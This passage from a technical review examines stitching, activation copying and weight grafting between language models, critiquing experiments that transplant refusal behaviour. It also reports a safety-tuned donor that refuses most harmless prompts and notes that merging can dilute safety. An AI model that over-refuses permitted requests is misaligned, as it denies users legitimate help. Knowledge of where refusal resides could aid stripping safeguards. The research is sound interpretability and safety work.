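*Model Alignment Search*, by Grant (2025), exchanges only part of the activation vector. The method learns one rotation for each network, Q for the recipient and R for the donor, that gathers the information relevant to behaviour into a few coordinates. A matrix S selects those coordinates. If r and d are the recipient's and donor's activations, the recipient continues from

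r′ = Q⁻¹[(I − S)Qr + SRd]

The rest of the recipient's activation stays in place, so the transplanted part has to work alongside it. Training also requires exchanges to work in both directions and between two inputs within the same network. Grant reports the result for the worst direction.

In small recurrent networks trained to count up to 20 symbols and then produce the same number, Grant's method needed about four dimensions to transfer the behaviour. A one-way stitch was almost perfect with a map of rank 2, whose outputs all lie in a two-dimensional plane. A stitch replaces the recipient's whole vector, so it needs only one adequate vector for each outcome. It can also use parts of the donor's activations that have no effect on the donor's own behaviour. Grant notes that the partial exchange reduces this problem but is not guaranteed to remove it.

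Grant also compared versions of the language model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B fine-tuned to be toxic or non-toxic. Activations transferred better between two toxic models than between a toxic and a non-toxic one, but transfer between two non-toxic models was not significantly better than transfer across the two groups. The experiment shows that the two kinds of fine-tuning left the models with different internals. It does not isolate toxicity, because transfer was scored by accuracy in predicting tokens, which could reflect any difference in the text the models had learned to produce.

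Stitching also has a theoretical link to measures that compare activations directly. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) uses kernel alignment, the family of measures that includes CKA, to bound the error of a stitched model on new data. The bound suggests that a good stitch should exist between two closely aligned representations, but it gives no reason to infer close alignment from a good stitch. Bansal and colleagues had already found good stitches between layers that were not closely aligned by CKA. On CIFAR-10, a network trained without labels stitched into an ordinary one with a penalty of at most 3 points, while CKA between their layers ranged from 0.35 to 0.9.

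### Moving features between language models

Most of this evidence concerns image classifiers with ten or so classes, where a handful of clusters can carry the whole task. A language model has to choose among tens of thousands of tokens at every position, so a few clusters can't do the same job. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, joined smaller and larger models from the same family, trained on the same data. They used direct matching to fit an affine map up from the smaller residual stream to the larger and another back down. With a and b as the two models' activations on the same token, they minimised

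‖T↑(a) − b‖² + ‖T↓(b) − a‖² + α‖T↓(T↑(a)) − a‖² + α‖T↑(T↓(b)) − b‖²

The last two terms train each map to undo the other, and α sets their weight. The table gives the next-token prediction loss, where lower is better.

| Models | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Smaller front, larger back | Larger front, smaller back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
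| Gemma-2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

Chen and colleagues describe these results as close to the original models' performance. The hybrids can predict text, which would be very hard if the models didn't share much of their structure. But every hybrid had a higher loss than the smaller model alone, although the GPT-2 hybrid with the smaller model's front came within 0.01. The Gemma hybrid with the smaller model's front and the larger model's back had a loss 0.92 above the larger model's, so on average it gave the correct token about 40% of the probability that the larger model did.

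Chen and colleagues also used the maps to transfer three interpretability tools between models. One was a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. They trained it on the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, then applied it without retraining to activations mapped down from the 160-million-parameter model. Across eight yes-or-no classification tasks, it was on average about as accurate as a probe trained directly on the larger model.

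Sparse autoencoders transferred less well. A sparse autoencoder represents an activation vector as a combination of a few features drawn from a large set. Merging the stitching maps into its weights gives a version for the larger model without further training. For the Gemma pair, that version left as much as 42% of the variance in the activations unexplained. One cause is that the smaller model's residual stream has fewer dimensions. The transferred autoencoder can detect and write features only within a subspace of that size, so it misses anything the larger model represents outside it. Still, for the Pythia pair, training that started from the transferred autoencoder took 30–50% less computation to reach a high level of explained variance than training from scratch, including the computation used for the stitch.

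Transferring steering vectors, the directions that researchers add to activations, gave mixed results. Chen and colleagues averaged the difference between Gemma-2 2B's activations on English text and on its translation, moved that vector to Gemma-2 9B, and tried to make the larger model reply in the other language. The moved vector worked about as well as one computed in the larger model for some languages, but hardly worked at all for others.

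If a property such as reply language transfers for some values but not others, one direction's success is weak evidence that another will transfer. Researchers have also transferred refusal through learned maps, but that does not show that honesty or a backdoor would transfer the same way. What a successful transfer shows also depends on the tool. A dishonesty probe that works in a second model shows that the information is readable there, but the model's answers may not depend on it. A steering vector that works shows that the second model's later layers respond to the direction.

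For a safety property, the main risk comes from the data used to fit T. Suppose researchers train T on prompts labelled "refuse" or "answer", and the hybrid then refuses harmful requests. Any donor that puts harmful and harmless prompts in separate clusters could produce that result, even one that never refuses anything. The experiment would be more informative if they fitted T by direct matching on ordinary text, froze it, and only then tested refusal. They could then repeat the procedure with a donor that lacks the safety training. If that hybrid refused as often, the donor's safety training could not be the source of the refusals. In a matched pair, the two networks already share coordinates, so researchers can leave out T and rule out a trained map as the source of the behaviour.

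## How does grafting weights differ from copying activations?

In a matched pair of networks, copying a layer's activations and grafting its weights can lead to opposite conclusions about whether that layer matters, because the grafted weights take their input from the recipient's own earlier layers.

### A signal written in layer 5 and gathered in layer 12

Suppose fine-tuning teaches a model to answer in capital letters on request by changing only layer 5. When the prompt contains the request, layer 5 of the fine-tuned model (the donor) writes a signal of size 1 into the residual stream, while layer 5 of the original model (the recipient) writes nothing. Layer 12 is the same in both models. One of its attention heads moves the signal to the last token, and later layers turn it into capital letters. If the score is the size of the signal that reaches the last token, the donor scores 1 and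 the recipient scores 0.

| Transplant into the recipient | Layer 5 writes | Layer 12 passes on | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy layer 12's output | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Graft layer 12's weights | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy layer 5's output | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Graft layer 5's weights | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Copying the donor's layer 12 output into the recipient fully recovers the property because that output already contains the signal from the donor's layer 5. Grafting layer 12's weights recovers none of it, because the recipient already had the same weights and its layer 5 still doesn't produce the signal they use. Activation copying therefore identifies both layers, since the signal passes through both, while grafting identifies only layer 5, where training changed the weights to produce the signal.

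Both answers are correct, but they suit different purposes. A developer could monitor the signal at layer 12. To undo the training by restoring old weights, however, the developer would have to restore layer 5, because restoring layer 12 would change nothing.

### Choosing the weights to graft

If D, R and H stand for all the weights of the donor, the recipient and the hybrid, a graft is

H = γ ⊙ D + (1 − γ) ⊙ R

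The mask γ is 1 for each weight that comes from the donor and 0 for each weight that stays, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Rearranging gives H = R + γ ⊙ (D − R), so a graft has no effect on weights that training left unchanged.

The mask can cover any set of weights, and Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, looked for the smallest set that would carry a skill. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a language model with roughly 100 million parameters, on 13 classification tasks such as judging whether a review is positive. Gradient descent can't adjust a mask of zeros and ones, so they replaced each choice with a number between 0 and 1. They started from a mask b that selected the weights that had moved most during fine-tuning, and learned which of its entries to flip:

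γ = b ⊙ (1 − σ(S)) + (1 − b) ⊙ σ(S)

The function σ maps each entry of S to a value between 0 and 1, where a value near 1 flips the corresponding entry of b. Training adjusted S to reduce the hybrid's error on the task, while the donor's and recipient's weights stayed fixed. Training began with almost no flips and ran for only 100 steps, which kept the mask small.

The final masks covered at most 0.01% of the weights, fewer than 8,500. With the larger training sets, the hybrids averaged 91.3% accuracy on single-sentence tasks, against 92.0% for the fully fine-tuned models, and 80.9% on sentence-pair tasks, against 84.3%. Panigrahi and colleagues describe this as recovering more than 95% of the fine-tuned performance, but their figure compares total accuracy, whereas a recovery fraction compares gains over a baseline. On QNLI, a yes-or-no task about whether a passage answers a question, the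 hybrid scored 84.7% and the donor 88.0%, a ratio of 96%. Guessing would score 50%, so the hybrid recovered 91% of the donor's gain over guessing.

The starting mask did much worse than the learned one at small sizes, so the weights that change most are not necessarily the most important. *Localize-and-Stitch* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2024) simplified the search by learning the mask directly and penalising its size. Grafting 1% of the weights kept 99% of the fine-tuned performance. Most of the chosen weights belonged to the normalisation steps, which rescale activations between the main computations, and few were in the earliest layers. He and colleagues suggest that these steps had to adjust because the fine-tuning text differed from the pretraining text. Each scale factor also multiplies a whole dimension of the activations, so changing a few thousand of them can have a large effect, and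 a small mask does not mean that training added little.

The minimum mask size also depends on the training method. Panigrahi and colleagues found small, effective masks after training with plain stochastic gradient descent. When they fine-tuned on a single task with AdamW, the optimiser most developers use for language models, they found none unless they penalised movement away from the original weights. They also found small masks with AdamW when they trained one model on eight tasks together.

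A learned mask raises the same concern as a stitching layer trained on task loss. The search can choose among 100 million weights, so it may find a combination that solves the task even though the donor mostly relies on other weights. In a model trained on eight tasks, the masks for different tasks hardly overlapped, and each graft improved only its own task and a few related ones. But each mask was trained to help its own task, so some of that specificity is expected. Resetting the chosen weights in the donor would show whether the donor depends on them.

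### Swapping whole layers

Layer swapping is the coarsest form of graft, with one choice per layer instead of one per weight. In *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models*, Bandarkar, Muller and colleagues (2024) used it to improve mathematical reasoning in languages that lack maths training data. They fine-tuned two sets of models from Llama 3.1 8B, one on English maths problems and the other on general, non-maths instructions in Swahili, Telugu, Bengali or Japanese.

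Bandarkar and colleagues first tried to find the maths skill by the size of the weight changes, but they had to keep the changes to more than 70–80% of the weights to preserve the gain. Selecting by layer worked better. The maths models kept their gain when the researchers reset the first five and last two of the 32 layers to their original values. In the language models, much of the change was in the first and last few layers, so the researchers put those layers into the maths models. The table gives average accuracy on grade-school maths problems in each language, using the default choice of layers.

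| Language | Original model | Language model | Maths model | Average of the two models' weights | Layer swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 24.8 | 24.7 | 29.5 | 29.3 | 32.4 |
| Telugu | 12.0 | 20.0 | 20.1 | 20.9 | 22.7 |
| Bengali | 29.2 | 33.5 | 38.3 | 36.8 | 37.1 |
| Japanese | 33.6 | 35.9 | 42.7 | 38.7 | 38.5 |

The swapped model did better than the maths model in Swahili and Telugu, but not in Bengali or Japanese. Bandarkar and colleagues suggest that swapping helps most in the languages where the original model is weakest, and note that their Japanese models were probably the weakest of the four sets. The reset is more informative than the swap for locating the maths skill, because it shows that the maths gain does not depend on the changes to the outer seven layers. It does not show which of the changes to the other 25 layers are needed.

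The experiment also bears on how much two related models can differ before their layers stop working together. Bandarkar and colleagues blended the two models' weights in the layers next to each join but found no significant benefit. They attribute this to short fine-tuning and expect that models trained for longer would need the blend.

### Changing the weights from token to token

Layer swaps and learned masks apply the same hybrid weights to every token, so they can show which weights carry a new fact, but not whether the model uses them while reading a name or just before it answers. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (Nief, Reber and colleagues, 2025) made the mask γ(c, t) depend on the token position t as well as the component c.

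In one example, the prompt is "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with", and fine-tuning has taught the donor the name of his co-star in an invented film. To test the name and the last token together, the researchers process "Brad Pitt" with the donor's weights and cache the resulting keys and values. They restore the recipient's weights for "starred in a movie", then load the donor's again for "with". At every step, attention can use the cached keys and values from earlier tokens, whichever model's weights produced them, so information that the donor's weights add at the name can still reach the last token.

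A graft leaves the current residual stream in place and changes only the next computation on it, so it separates these steps more cleanly than copying residual-stream activations could. At a late layer, the last token's activations already include whatever information attention has moved there from the name. At an early layer, replacing the activations may remove information that determines which tokens the model attends to next.

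Nief and colleagues fine-tuned four models of 1.2 to 2.8 billion parameters on 1,000 invented sets of film facts. They counted an answer as correct if the right name was among the model's five most likely next tokens. Grafting all the donor's weights at the first actor's name and at the last token performed nearly as well as the fully fine-tuned model. In some cases, grafting at only one of the two places was enough for good performance. They describe two ways a model can produce a new fact. In "enrichment", the model adds the fact to the name's representation while processing the name. In "recall", it retrieves the fact at the last token, even if the name's representation does not contain it.

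The complement test grafted the donor's weights everywhere except at those two places. Accuracy was near zero, about the same as for the original model, so the other positions could not supply the fact on their own. The model therefore needs at least one of the two routes, but this test doesn't show that it needs both. When the graft left out only the last token, accuracy was again near zero for three of the four models, so those three needed the trained weights there. GPT-2 XL did much better, and Nief and colleagues suspect that its other tokens can also extract the fact from an enriched name.

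Fine-tuning Gemma on Wikipedia articles about 20 recent films also produced the two-route pattern, though each route alone was weaker. Gentler fine-tuning on the invented films, with general text mixed in, weakened each route alone too.

To find out which components recall facts, the researchers separated learning a fact from learning the form of the question. They used a known weakness of language models, which usually fail to learn that B starred with A if they have only seen "A starred with B". They trained one model on a single order of the names and another on both orders. The first learned the sentence form but not the reversed facts, and the second learned both.

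They then grafted parts of the second model into the first at the last token. In Gemma and Llama, grafting attention output matrices and feed-forward layers from the last quarter of the network recovered most of the difference. Grafting the rest of attention too added little, but leaving out the output matrices clearly reduced accuracy. When the recipient was the original model, which had not learned the sentence form, it also needed trained attention at the name and the last token.

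Geva and others had earlier found that disabling attention while a model recalls a fact does more damage than disabling the feed-forward layers. Layer 12 in the capital-letters example shows how both results can be right. Disabling attention cuts off information that the answer depends on, even if learning the new fact hardly changed the attention weights.

### Tracing a learned instruction to single neurons

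Sun and colleagues compared grafting and activation copying directly, down to single heads and neurons. They studied original and instruction-tuned versions of Llama models with 3, 8 and 13 billion parameters. The tasks included writing only in capitals, avoiding commas and adding a title in a set format.

These behaviours extend over a whole answer, so the probability of one next token measures them poorly. Sun and colleagues instead used an internal measure. They ran the tuned model on prompts with and without the instruction and averaged the difference in its residual stream at a chosen token position, which gave an anchor direction for each layer. They added each direction to the original model and kept the layer where this best made it follow the instruction. The anchor was at layer 17 of 28 in the smallest model, 20 of 32 in the middle one and 27 of 40 in the largest. They studied only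 six tasks because the directions for the others in the benchmark were too weak to use.

Weight Patching then grafts one component at a time. For a head, it replaces the query and output matrices. For a feed-forward neuron, it replaces one column each of the gate and input ("up") matrices, which determine when and how strongly the neuron responds. It also replaces the row of the output ("down") matrix that determines what the neuron writes. If F is the similarity between a model's residual stream at the anchor and the anchor direction, the score of component c is the average over prompts of

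E(c) = [F(hybrid) − F(recipient)] / [F(donor) − F(recipient)]

This is the recovery fraction, measured on the internal signal instead of the behaviour. A high score means that the graft helps to produce the signal. Finding out whether the model then follows the instruction requires a separate test.

The 3-billion-parameter model has more than 200,000 neurons, and grafting each in turn took about 25 hours. For the 13-billion-parameter model, it took about 20 days. Sun and colleagues therefore estimated the effect from the slope of F at the recipient's weights:

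F(hybrid) − F(recipient) ≈ Σₚ (Dₚ − Rₚ) × ∂F/∂Rₚ

The sum covers the weights p in the component. Each term is the change in a weight during training multiplied by the signal's sensitivity to that weight. One set of gradients gives estimates for every component, which reduced the time to 6 seconds for the smallest model and 28 seconds for the largest.

The estimate misses changes that work together. A neuron's activity is the product of two factors, one from the gate and one from the input matrix. If training raises both from 1 to 2, the product rises from 1 to 4, an increase of 3, but the estimate adds the two separate effects and gives an increase of only 2. The estimate and the exact method shared 80% of their top 1,000 neurons in the smallest model, 53% in the 8-billion-parameter model and 49% in the largest. Sun and colleagues ran exact neuron grafts in only a few cases, so most of their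 neuron rankings depend on the estimate, and those for the larger models are less reliable.

On the capital-letters task, activation copying identified mainly attention heads in the middle layers, while Weight Patching identified more neurons in early layers. The two rankings overlapped little, as expected if the heads were like layer 12 in the example and the neurons like layer 5. Sun and colleagues tested this by disabling components in the tuned model and grafting them into the original model.

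| Components | Ranked by | Disabled in the tuned model | Grafted into the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle-layer heads | Activation copying | Performance falls sharply | Little recovery |
| Early neurons | Weight Patching | Performance falls sharply | Much stronger recovery |
| Neurons after the anchor layer | Effect on next-token probabilities | Performance falls sharply | Large recovery |

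Sun and colleagues conclude that early neurons carry the trained change, middle-layer heads gather and route the signal, and later neurons turn it into text. In the tuned model, the important heads attended much more to the instruction than the same heads did in the original model. Gemma 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5 models with 2 to 7 billion parameters showed a similar contrast between heads and neurons. But the neurons differed from task to task, and grafting the 2,000 early neurons ranked highest for one instruction mostly restored that instruction and not the other five.

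The evidence that heads only route the signal is incomplete because the head grafts leave out the key and value matrices. If training changed how a head uses those matrices to take information from earlier tokens, Weight Patching would not detect the change, and the head could look like an unchanged router.

To connect the two rankings, Sun and colleagues started from the 20 heads that activation copying ranked highest and searched for the neurons that feed into them. For each head, they compared the 200 highest-scoring neurons from this search with the 200 that Weight Patching ranked highest. In the smallest model, the average overlap was 51% on the capital-letters task and 35% across all six tasks, compared with well under 1% expected by chance. But both neuron rankings multiply the same weight changes by a gradient, so neurons that changed a lot tend to score highly in both. This makes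 the overlap weaker evidence of a link between early neurons and middle heads than its size suggests.

Sun and colleagues also used the scores to merge a coding model with an instruction-following model, setting each model's share of every head and neuron according to the scores. The merged model reached 54.0 on instruction following, compared with 40.3 for simple averaging and 35.5 for the instruction-following model alone. The scores therefore identify weights worth keeping, whether or not the account of carriers and routers is right in detail.

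### What each method can miss

A grafted part still gets its inputs from the recipient's other layers, and those inputs may lack something the part needs. If training had also changed layer 12 in the capital-letters example, so that only the donor's version could use the signal, grafting either layer alone would recover nothing.

Something like this may happen among Sun and colleagues' early neurons. No single neuron accounted for the behaviour, but disabling a fairly small group made it collapse. Grafting such neurons one at a time can understate their importance, so researchers also need to graft them in groups. The refusal graft that copied all of a model's feed-forward weights did this on a much larger scale. A mixture of weights can also fail simply because the parts don't work well together. Some of Nief and colleagues' hybrids assigned most of the probability to common words such as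 "the".

Activation copying has the opposite limitation, because copied activations carry the results of all the donor's earlier computation. Researchers can copy only one head's output, a head's attention pattern, or a few directions in activation space, but they may then leave out something the behaviour depends on.

In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month comes four months after June. The original model answered 36.3% correctly, and fine-tuning on the answers raised this to 71.9%. Llama represents the numbers in such sums partly as positions on circles, and fine-tuning made those circles more regular. The researchers copied the fine-tuned model's activations into the original, but only within the 14 dimensions that held the circles for the starting month and the number of months to add. Accuracy rose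 only to 37.3%, no more than when they copied 14 random directions.

Todd and colleagues then trained another model to make those circles more regular, without training it on the answers. That model reached 73.3%, but copying the same 14 dimensions of its activations into the original model also did almost nothing. Training on those dimensions had changed other activations that the answer depended on. When they instead copied the 16 directions in which the two models' activations differed most, they recovered most of the gain. A copy limited to a refusal or truth direction could fail in the same way, even if the rest of the donor's activations at that layer carry the behaviour.

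## Which weights carry refusal?

Zong and colleagues tested a second model pair and again found the advantage of feed-forward over attention weights seen in the opening case. But in the first pair, the number of weights moved could explain the whole gap. The study's other main finding, that layers 8 to 11 matter most, rests on small differences.

### The hybrids and what they refused

The first pair, from the opening case, is two Qwen models with 28 layers each. The second pair is two Llama models with 32 layers each. Its recipient is Llama-3.1-8B, and its donor is saferlhf_ultra_sft, which was fine-tuned on safety data. For each pair, the researchers took a run of layers and moved all the feed-forward weights, all the attention weights, or both from the donor to the recipient.

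The hybrids received 30 harmful requests from each of three collections, TwinPrompt, SGXSTest and AdvBench. The first two match each harmful request with a harmless one in similar words. A larger test, built only for the Qwen pair, used 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. Every set, including the harmless ones, contains only prompts that the donor refused and the recipient answered.

| Weights moved | Qwen pair: three sets of 30 harmful | Qwen pair: 100 harmful | Qwen pair: 100 harmless | Llama pair: three sets of 30 harmful |
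|---|---|---|---|---|
| All feed-forward | 19, 17, 27 | 61 | 33 | 21, 4, 17 |
| All attention | 5, 2, 10 | 8 | 2 | 5, 0, 0 |
| First half of layers | 8, 11, 10 | 24 | 4 | 18, 2, 10 |
| Second half of layers | 9, 11, 18 | 44 | 7 | 0, 2, 0 |
| First five layers | 1, 3, 2 | 8 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Middle five layers | 8, 2, 11 | 8 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Last five layers | 4, 2, 7 | 8 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Counts out of 30 are imprecise. The 95% Wilson intervals are 46–78% for 19 refusals, 7–34% for 5 and 0–11% for none. Chance would not easily produce the gap between feed-forward and attention weights on TwinPrompt, but it could easily produce a difference of two or three refusals. On the 100 harmful prompts, the intervals are 51–70% for the feed-forward hybrid and 4–15% for the attention hybrid.

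The Llama pair is harder to interpret because its donor descends from the instruct version of Llama-3.1-8B, while the recipient is the base model. A transplant between them moves general instruction training as well as safety training. Small transplants may have failed in this pair because the recipient still didn't behave like a chat assistant, even if the moved weights are involved in refusal.

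### A donor that refuses too much

The feed-forward hybrid's 33 refusals of harmless prompts reflect the same tendency in its donor. In *RealSafe-R1*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained the donor only on harmful prompts, each paired with a refusal, and tested it on XSTest, which includes safe prompts worded to resemble unsafe ones. The 7-billion-parameter model fully refused 98.0% of the unsafe prompts and 88.8% of the safe ones, compared with 35.5% and 8.4% for the original model. It over-refused more than the other four sizes they trained. The 32-billion-parameter version refused 18.8% of the safe prompts.

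Because of the filtering, the donor refused all 100 harmless prompts in the transplant study. The feed-forward hybrid recovered 33% of those refusals, compared with 61% for harmful prompts. It was more discriminating than the donor on these prompts, and the 33% is a poor guide to how often it would refuse ordinary harmless requests. Still, the transplant transferred some broad tendency to refuse. Moving the second half of all the layers gave a better balance, as that hybrid refused 44 harmful prompts and 7 harmless ones.

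Zong and colleagues suggest that the Llama donor's signal may be more selective, since the feed-forward hybrid refused none of the harmless TwinPrompt requests. But only five of those requests survived the filter, so the 95% interval for the refusal rate runs from 0 to 43%. The same hybrid refused 3 of 18 harmless SGXSTest prompts.

### Does the kind of weight matter, or only the number?

The published layer widths give the number of weights of each kind. If d is the width of the residual stream, m the width of the feed-forward layer, k the combined width of the key heads and L the number of layers, then

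feed-forward weights = 3dmL

attention weights = (2d² + 2dk)L

The Qwen pair has the same widths as Qwen2.5-7B. *Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size* (Kannekanti, Chavan and Sandilya, 2026) lists d = 3,584, m = 18,944 and 28 layers, with four key heads of width 128, so k = 512. These dimensions give 5.70 billion feed-forward weights and 0.82 billion attention weights, a ratio of 6.9. The widths for the 8-billion-parameter model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) give 5.64 billion feed-forward weights and 1.34 billion attention weights, a ratio of 4.2.

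The feed-forward hybrid received 6.9 times as many weights as the attention hybrid and refused 7.6 times as many of the 100 harmful prompts. This comparison is rough because refusals need not rise in proportion to the number of weights moved. A proper control would move a random seventh of the feed-forward neurons in every layer, but Zong and colleagues ran no size-matched control.

Another of their experiments allows a comparison between nearly equal numbers of weights. They split the feed-forward weights into blocks of four consecutive layers and moved one block at a time. In the Qwen pair, each block holds 0.81 billion weights, almost exactly as many as all the attention layers together. Single blocks produced between 4 and 13 refusals on the 100 harmful prompts, with an average of 7 or 8, while the attention weights produced 8. On the sets of 30, the attention weights did better than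 the average block on TwinPrompt and AdvBench and slightly worse on SGXSTest. The Qwen results therefore give no reason to think that feed-forward layers carry more refusal per weight than attention layers.

The Llama results are mixed. Two blocks hold about as many weights as all the attention layers. The two-block hybrids chosen by a search for the most refusals scored 4, 1 and 2 on the three sets, and the attention hybrid scored 5, 0 and 0. The full feed-forward transplant gave 17 refusals on AdvBench. If refusals were proportional to the number of transplanted weights, the attention hybrid should have given about four on that set, but it gave none. Either the kind of weight matters here, or refusal appears only once enough trained weights are in place.

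Some of the low scores in the Qwen pair may not come from the transplants. The researchers selected prompts that the recipient had answered once, but they sampled at temperature 0.6, which leaves some randomness, so the recipient might refuse some of those prompts on another run. This is a particular concern because it refuses about a third of XSTest's unsafe prompts. Four quite different transplants (attention, and the first, middle and last five layers) each gave exactly 8 refusals out of 100. Running the unmodified recipient again on the same prompts would show how many of those refusals to expect without a transplant.

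### Layers 8 to 11

To find which depths matter, Zong and colleagues used a greedy search. Starting from the recipient, they added one feed-forward block at a time, always choosing the one that produced the most refusals together with those already added, until every block was in place. They broke ties by choosing the block that gave more safe answers that weren't refusals. Layers 8 to 11 came first in all six searches, one for each combination of pair and harmful collection.

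The margins were tiny. In the Qwen pair, this block led by 7 refusals to 6 on TwinPrompt and 10 to 9 on AdvBench, and it tied with four others on SGXSTest. In the Llama pair, it led by 2 to 1 and 1 to 0 on the same two tests, and every block scored zero on SGXSTest. Any one of these results could be luck, but all six searches started with this block, which would happen only about once in 25,000 attempts if the blocks were equally good. It also ranked first in the larger Qwen test, with 13 refusals to 11 for layers 20 to 23. The block probably has a small advantage.

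After the first pick, the blocks chosen using different collections overlap about as much as random picks would. The second and third picks on any two collections have an average of 0.67 blocks in common, in both the Qwen and Llama pairs. Random picks from the remaining blocks would have 0.67 in common in the Qwen pair and 0.57 in the Llama pair. This comparison follows *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026), which tests methods of locating safety by checking whether they find overlapping weights when given different datasets.

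The larger transplants also make it hard to say that refusal is in the middle of the network. The two halves of a model have equal numbers of weights, so they can be compared without correcting for size. In the Qwen pair, the second half transferred 44 refusals and the first half 24, even though the first half contains layers 8 to 11. The search on the 100 prompts fits this result, since the three blocks it picked after layers 8 to 11 cover layers 16 to 27. *Tripwire* (2026), which looks for individual neurons involved in safety, also finds most of them in layers 15 to 21 of Qwen2.5-7B. The Llama pair shows the opposite pattern, with 30 refusals out of 90 from the first half and 2 from the second. The most useful block may be in the same place in both pairs, but the rest of the transferable refusal is in different places.

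### Can moving fewer blocks work better?

Adding the last block sometimes lowered the number of refusals. On the 100 harmful prompts, refusals rose from 13 with one block through 29, 42, 52 and 54 to 64 with six, then fell to 61 with all seven. Zong and colleagues saw at least one such drop in five of their six smaller searches and concluded that the blocks interact.

The drop from 64 to 61 is too small to support that conclusion. Both hybrids were tested on the same prompts, so the fairest comparison uses only the prompts on which they differ. In the case most favorable to the claim, they differ on three prompts, all refused only by the six-block hybrid, and even then a paired test gives p = 0.25. For the largest drop in any of the searches, from 24 to 19 on TwinPrompt, the lowest possible p-value is 0.06. The search also chose each set of blocks by its score on the same prompts, which tends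 to inflate the best result.

A test on OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that often provoke refusals, unintentionally shows how much the scores vary for the same model. The researchers added blocks in the order found on each of the three harmful collections and counted refusals on 30 OR-Bench prompts. Once all seven blocks are in place, every order produces the same hybrid. In the Qwen pair, that hybrid refused 3 prompts under two of the orders and 6 under the third.

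The same caution applies to single layers. On AdvBench, layer 8 alone gave 6 refusals, layers 8 and 9 together gave 2, and all four layers of the block gave 10. On SGXSTest, layer 8 alone gave 5 and the whole block gave 3. Blocks may well interact, as other transplant experiments have found, but showing it here would require repeated runs.

In the larger test, the figures for six blocks, 64 harmful and 23 harmless prompts refused, come from separate searches that produced different hybrids. The hybrid that refused 64 harmful prompts lacks the donor's layers 0 to 3, and the one that refused 23 harmless prompts lacks layers 16 to 19. The test therefore also does not show that six blocks improve both kinds of refusal at once.

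### Refusal from about a million weights

A much smaller transplant can also add refusal if the weights are chosen individually. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *CNT*, describe Cross-Model Neuron Transfer, which selects single weights rather than whole neurons, despite its name.

The method starts with a compatibility score, which the researchers call the neural transfer rejection rate. They replace a random 10% of the recipient's weights with the donor's, measure how much the recipient's predictions change, and repeat this M times:

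score = (1/M) Σₘ D(P ‖ Pₘ)

P is the recipient's probability distribution over the next token, and Pₘ is the m-th hybrid's. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, averaged over a set of texts. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. A low score means that the donor's weights change the recipient's predictions little. The average score was 0.013 among Llama-3-8B and models derived from it, and 0.039 between Llama-3.1-8B and those derived models.

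The score measures how much a transplant disturbs the recipient, so it mixes compatibility with similarity. A donor identical to the recipient would score zero but contribute nothing. A simple distance between the two sets of weights ranked pairs similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.77.

To choose the weights, Zhao and colleagues use pairs of requests that differ mainly in harmfulness, such as "How to perform a phishing attack?" and "How to protect against phishing attacks?". Their loss function 𝓛 is low when the hybrid behaves like the donor on harmful requests and like the recipient on harmless ones. They move from the recipient's weights R to the donor's weights D in N equal steps and score each weight i by

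Aᵢ = −[(Dᵢ − Rᵢ)/N] × Σₖ ∂𝓛/∂θᵢ

where each slope comes from the blended model θ at step k. Averaging the slope along the whole line picks up the joint effects of several changed weights, which Sun and colleagues' faster estimate missed. The researchers then transfer the weights with the highest scores, halving the number until refusal or general ability suffers.

They added refusal to two chat models that were derived from Llama-3-8B and had little safety training. The donor was Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Refusal accuracy is the share of 600 requests handled correctly, which means refusing the 300 harmful ones and answering the 300 harmless ones. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The table gives changes in refusal accuracy in percentage points and changes in MMLU in points.

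| Method | Hermes-2-Pro: refusal accuracy | Hermes-2-Pro: MMLU | SFR-Iterative-DPO: refusal accuracy | SFR-Iterative-DPO: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron transfer | +44.7 | +0.2 | +37.0 | +0.3 |
| Low-rank fine-tuning on refusals | +34.3 | −0.2 | +33.5 | −0.2 |
| Model Surgery (direct weight editing) | +26.7 | −4.5 | +30.8 | −12.5 |

The transfers moved about 1.8 million weights (0.023%) for Hermes and about 1 million (0.012%) for the other model. Hermes's score rose from about 50%, the score of a model that answers everything, to 94.7%. It got 32 of 600 answers wrong after the transfer, so it refused at most 11% of the harmless requests. Moving more weights helped up to a point, after which the benefit levelled off or fell.

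A few weights scattered through the network can therefore be enough to transfer refusal, provided that the recipient is already a capable chat model with the same ancestor as the donor. As with learned masks, the donor itself may not rely on those weights. The refusal experiments need a matched random control, which Zhao and colleagues tried only in a separate experiment on stereotypes in a Llama model. There, the chosen weights lowered a stereotype score from 77.5 to 64.7, while an equal number of random weights lowered it only to 77.1.

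### Diluted refusal in merged models

Earlier work on model merging, which blends the weights of whole models, showed that refusal can pass between related models or fade when they are mixed. Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024), in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, found that common merging methods pass on a model's unsafe behaviour along with its expertise. They addressed this by including safety examples in the data that guide the merge. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) blended each of two instruct models with its own base model. As the base model's share grew, scores on a test of toxic text fell to about the base model's level. Researchers have also used merging to restore safety lost in fine-tuning, according to the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026).

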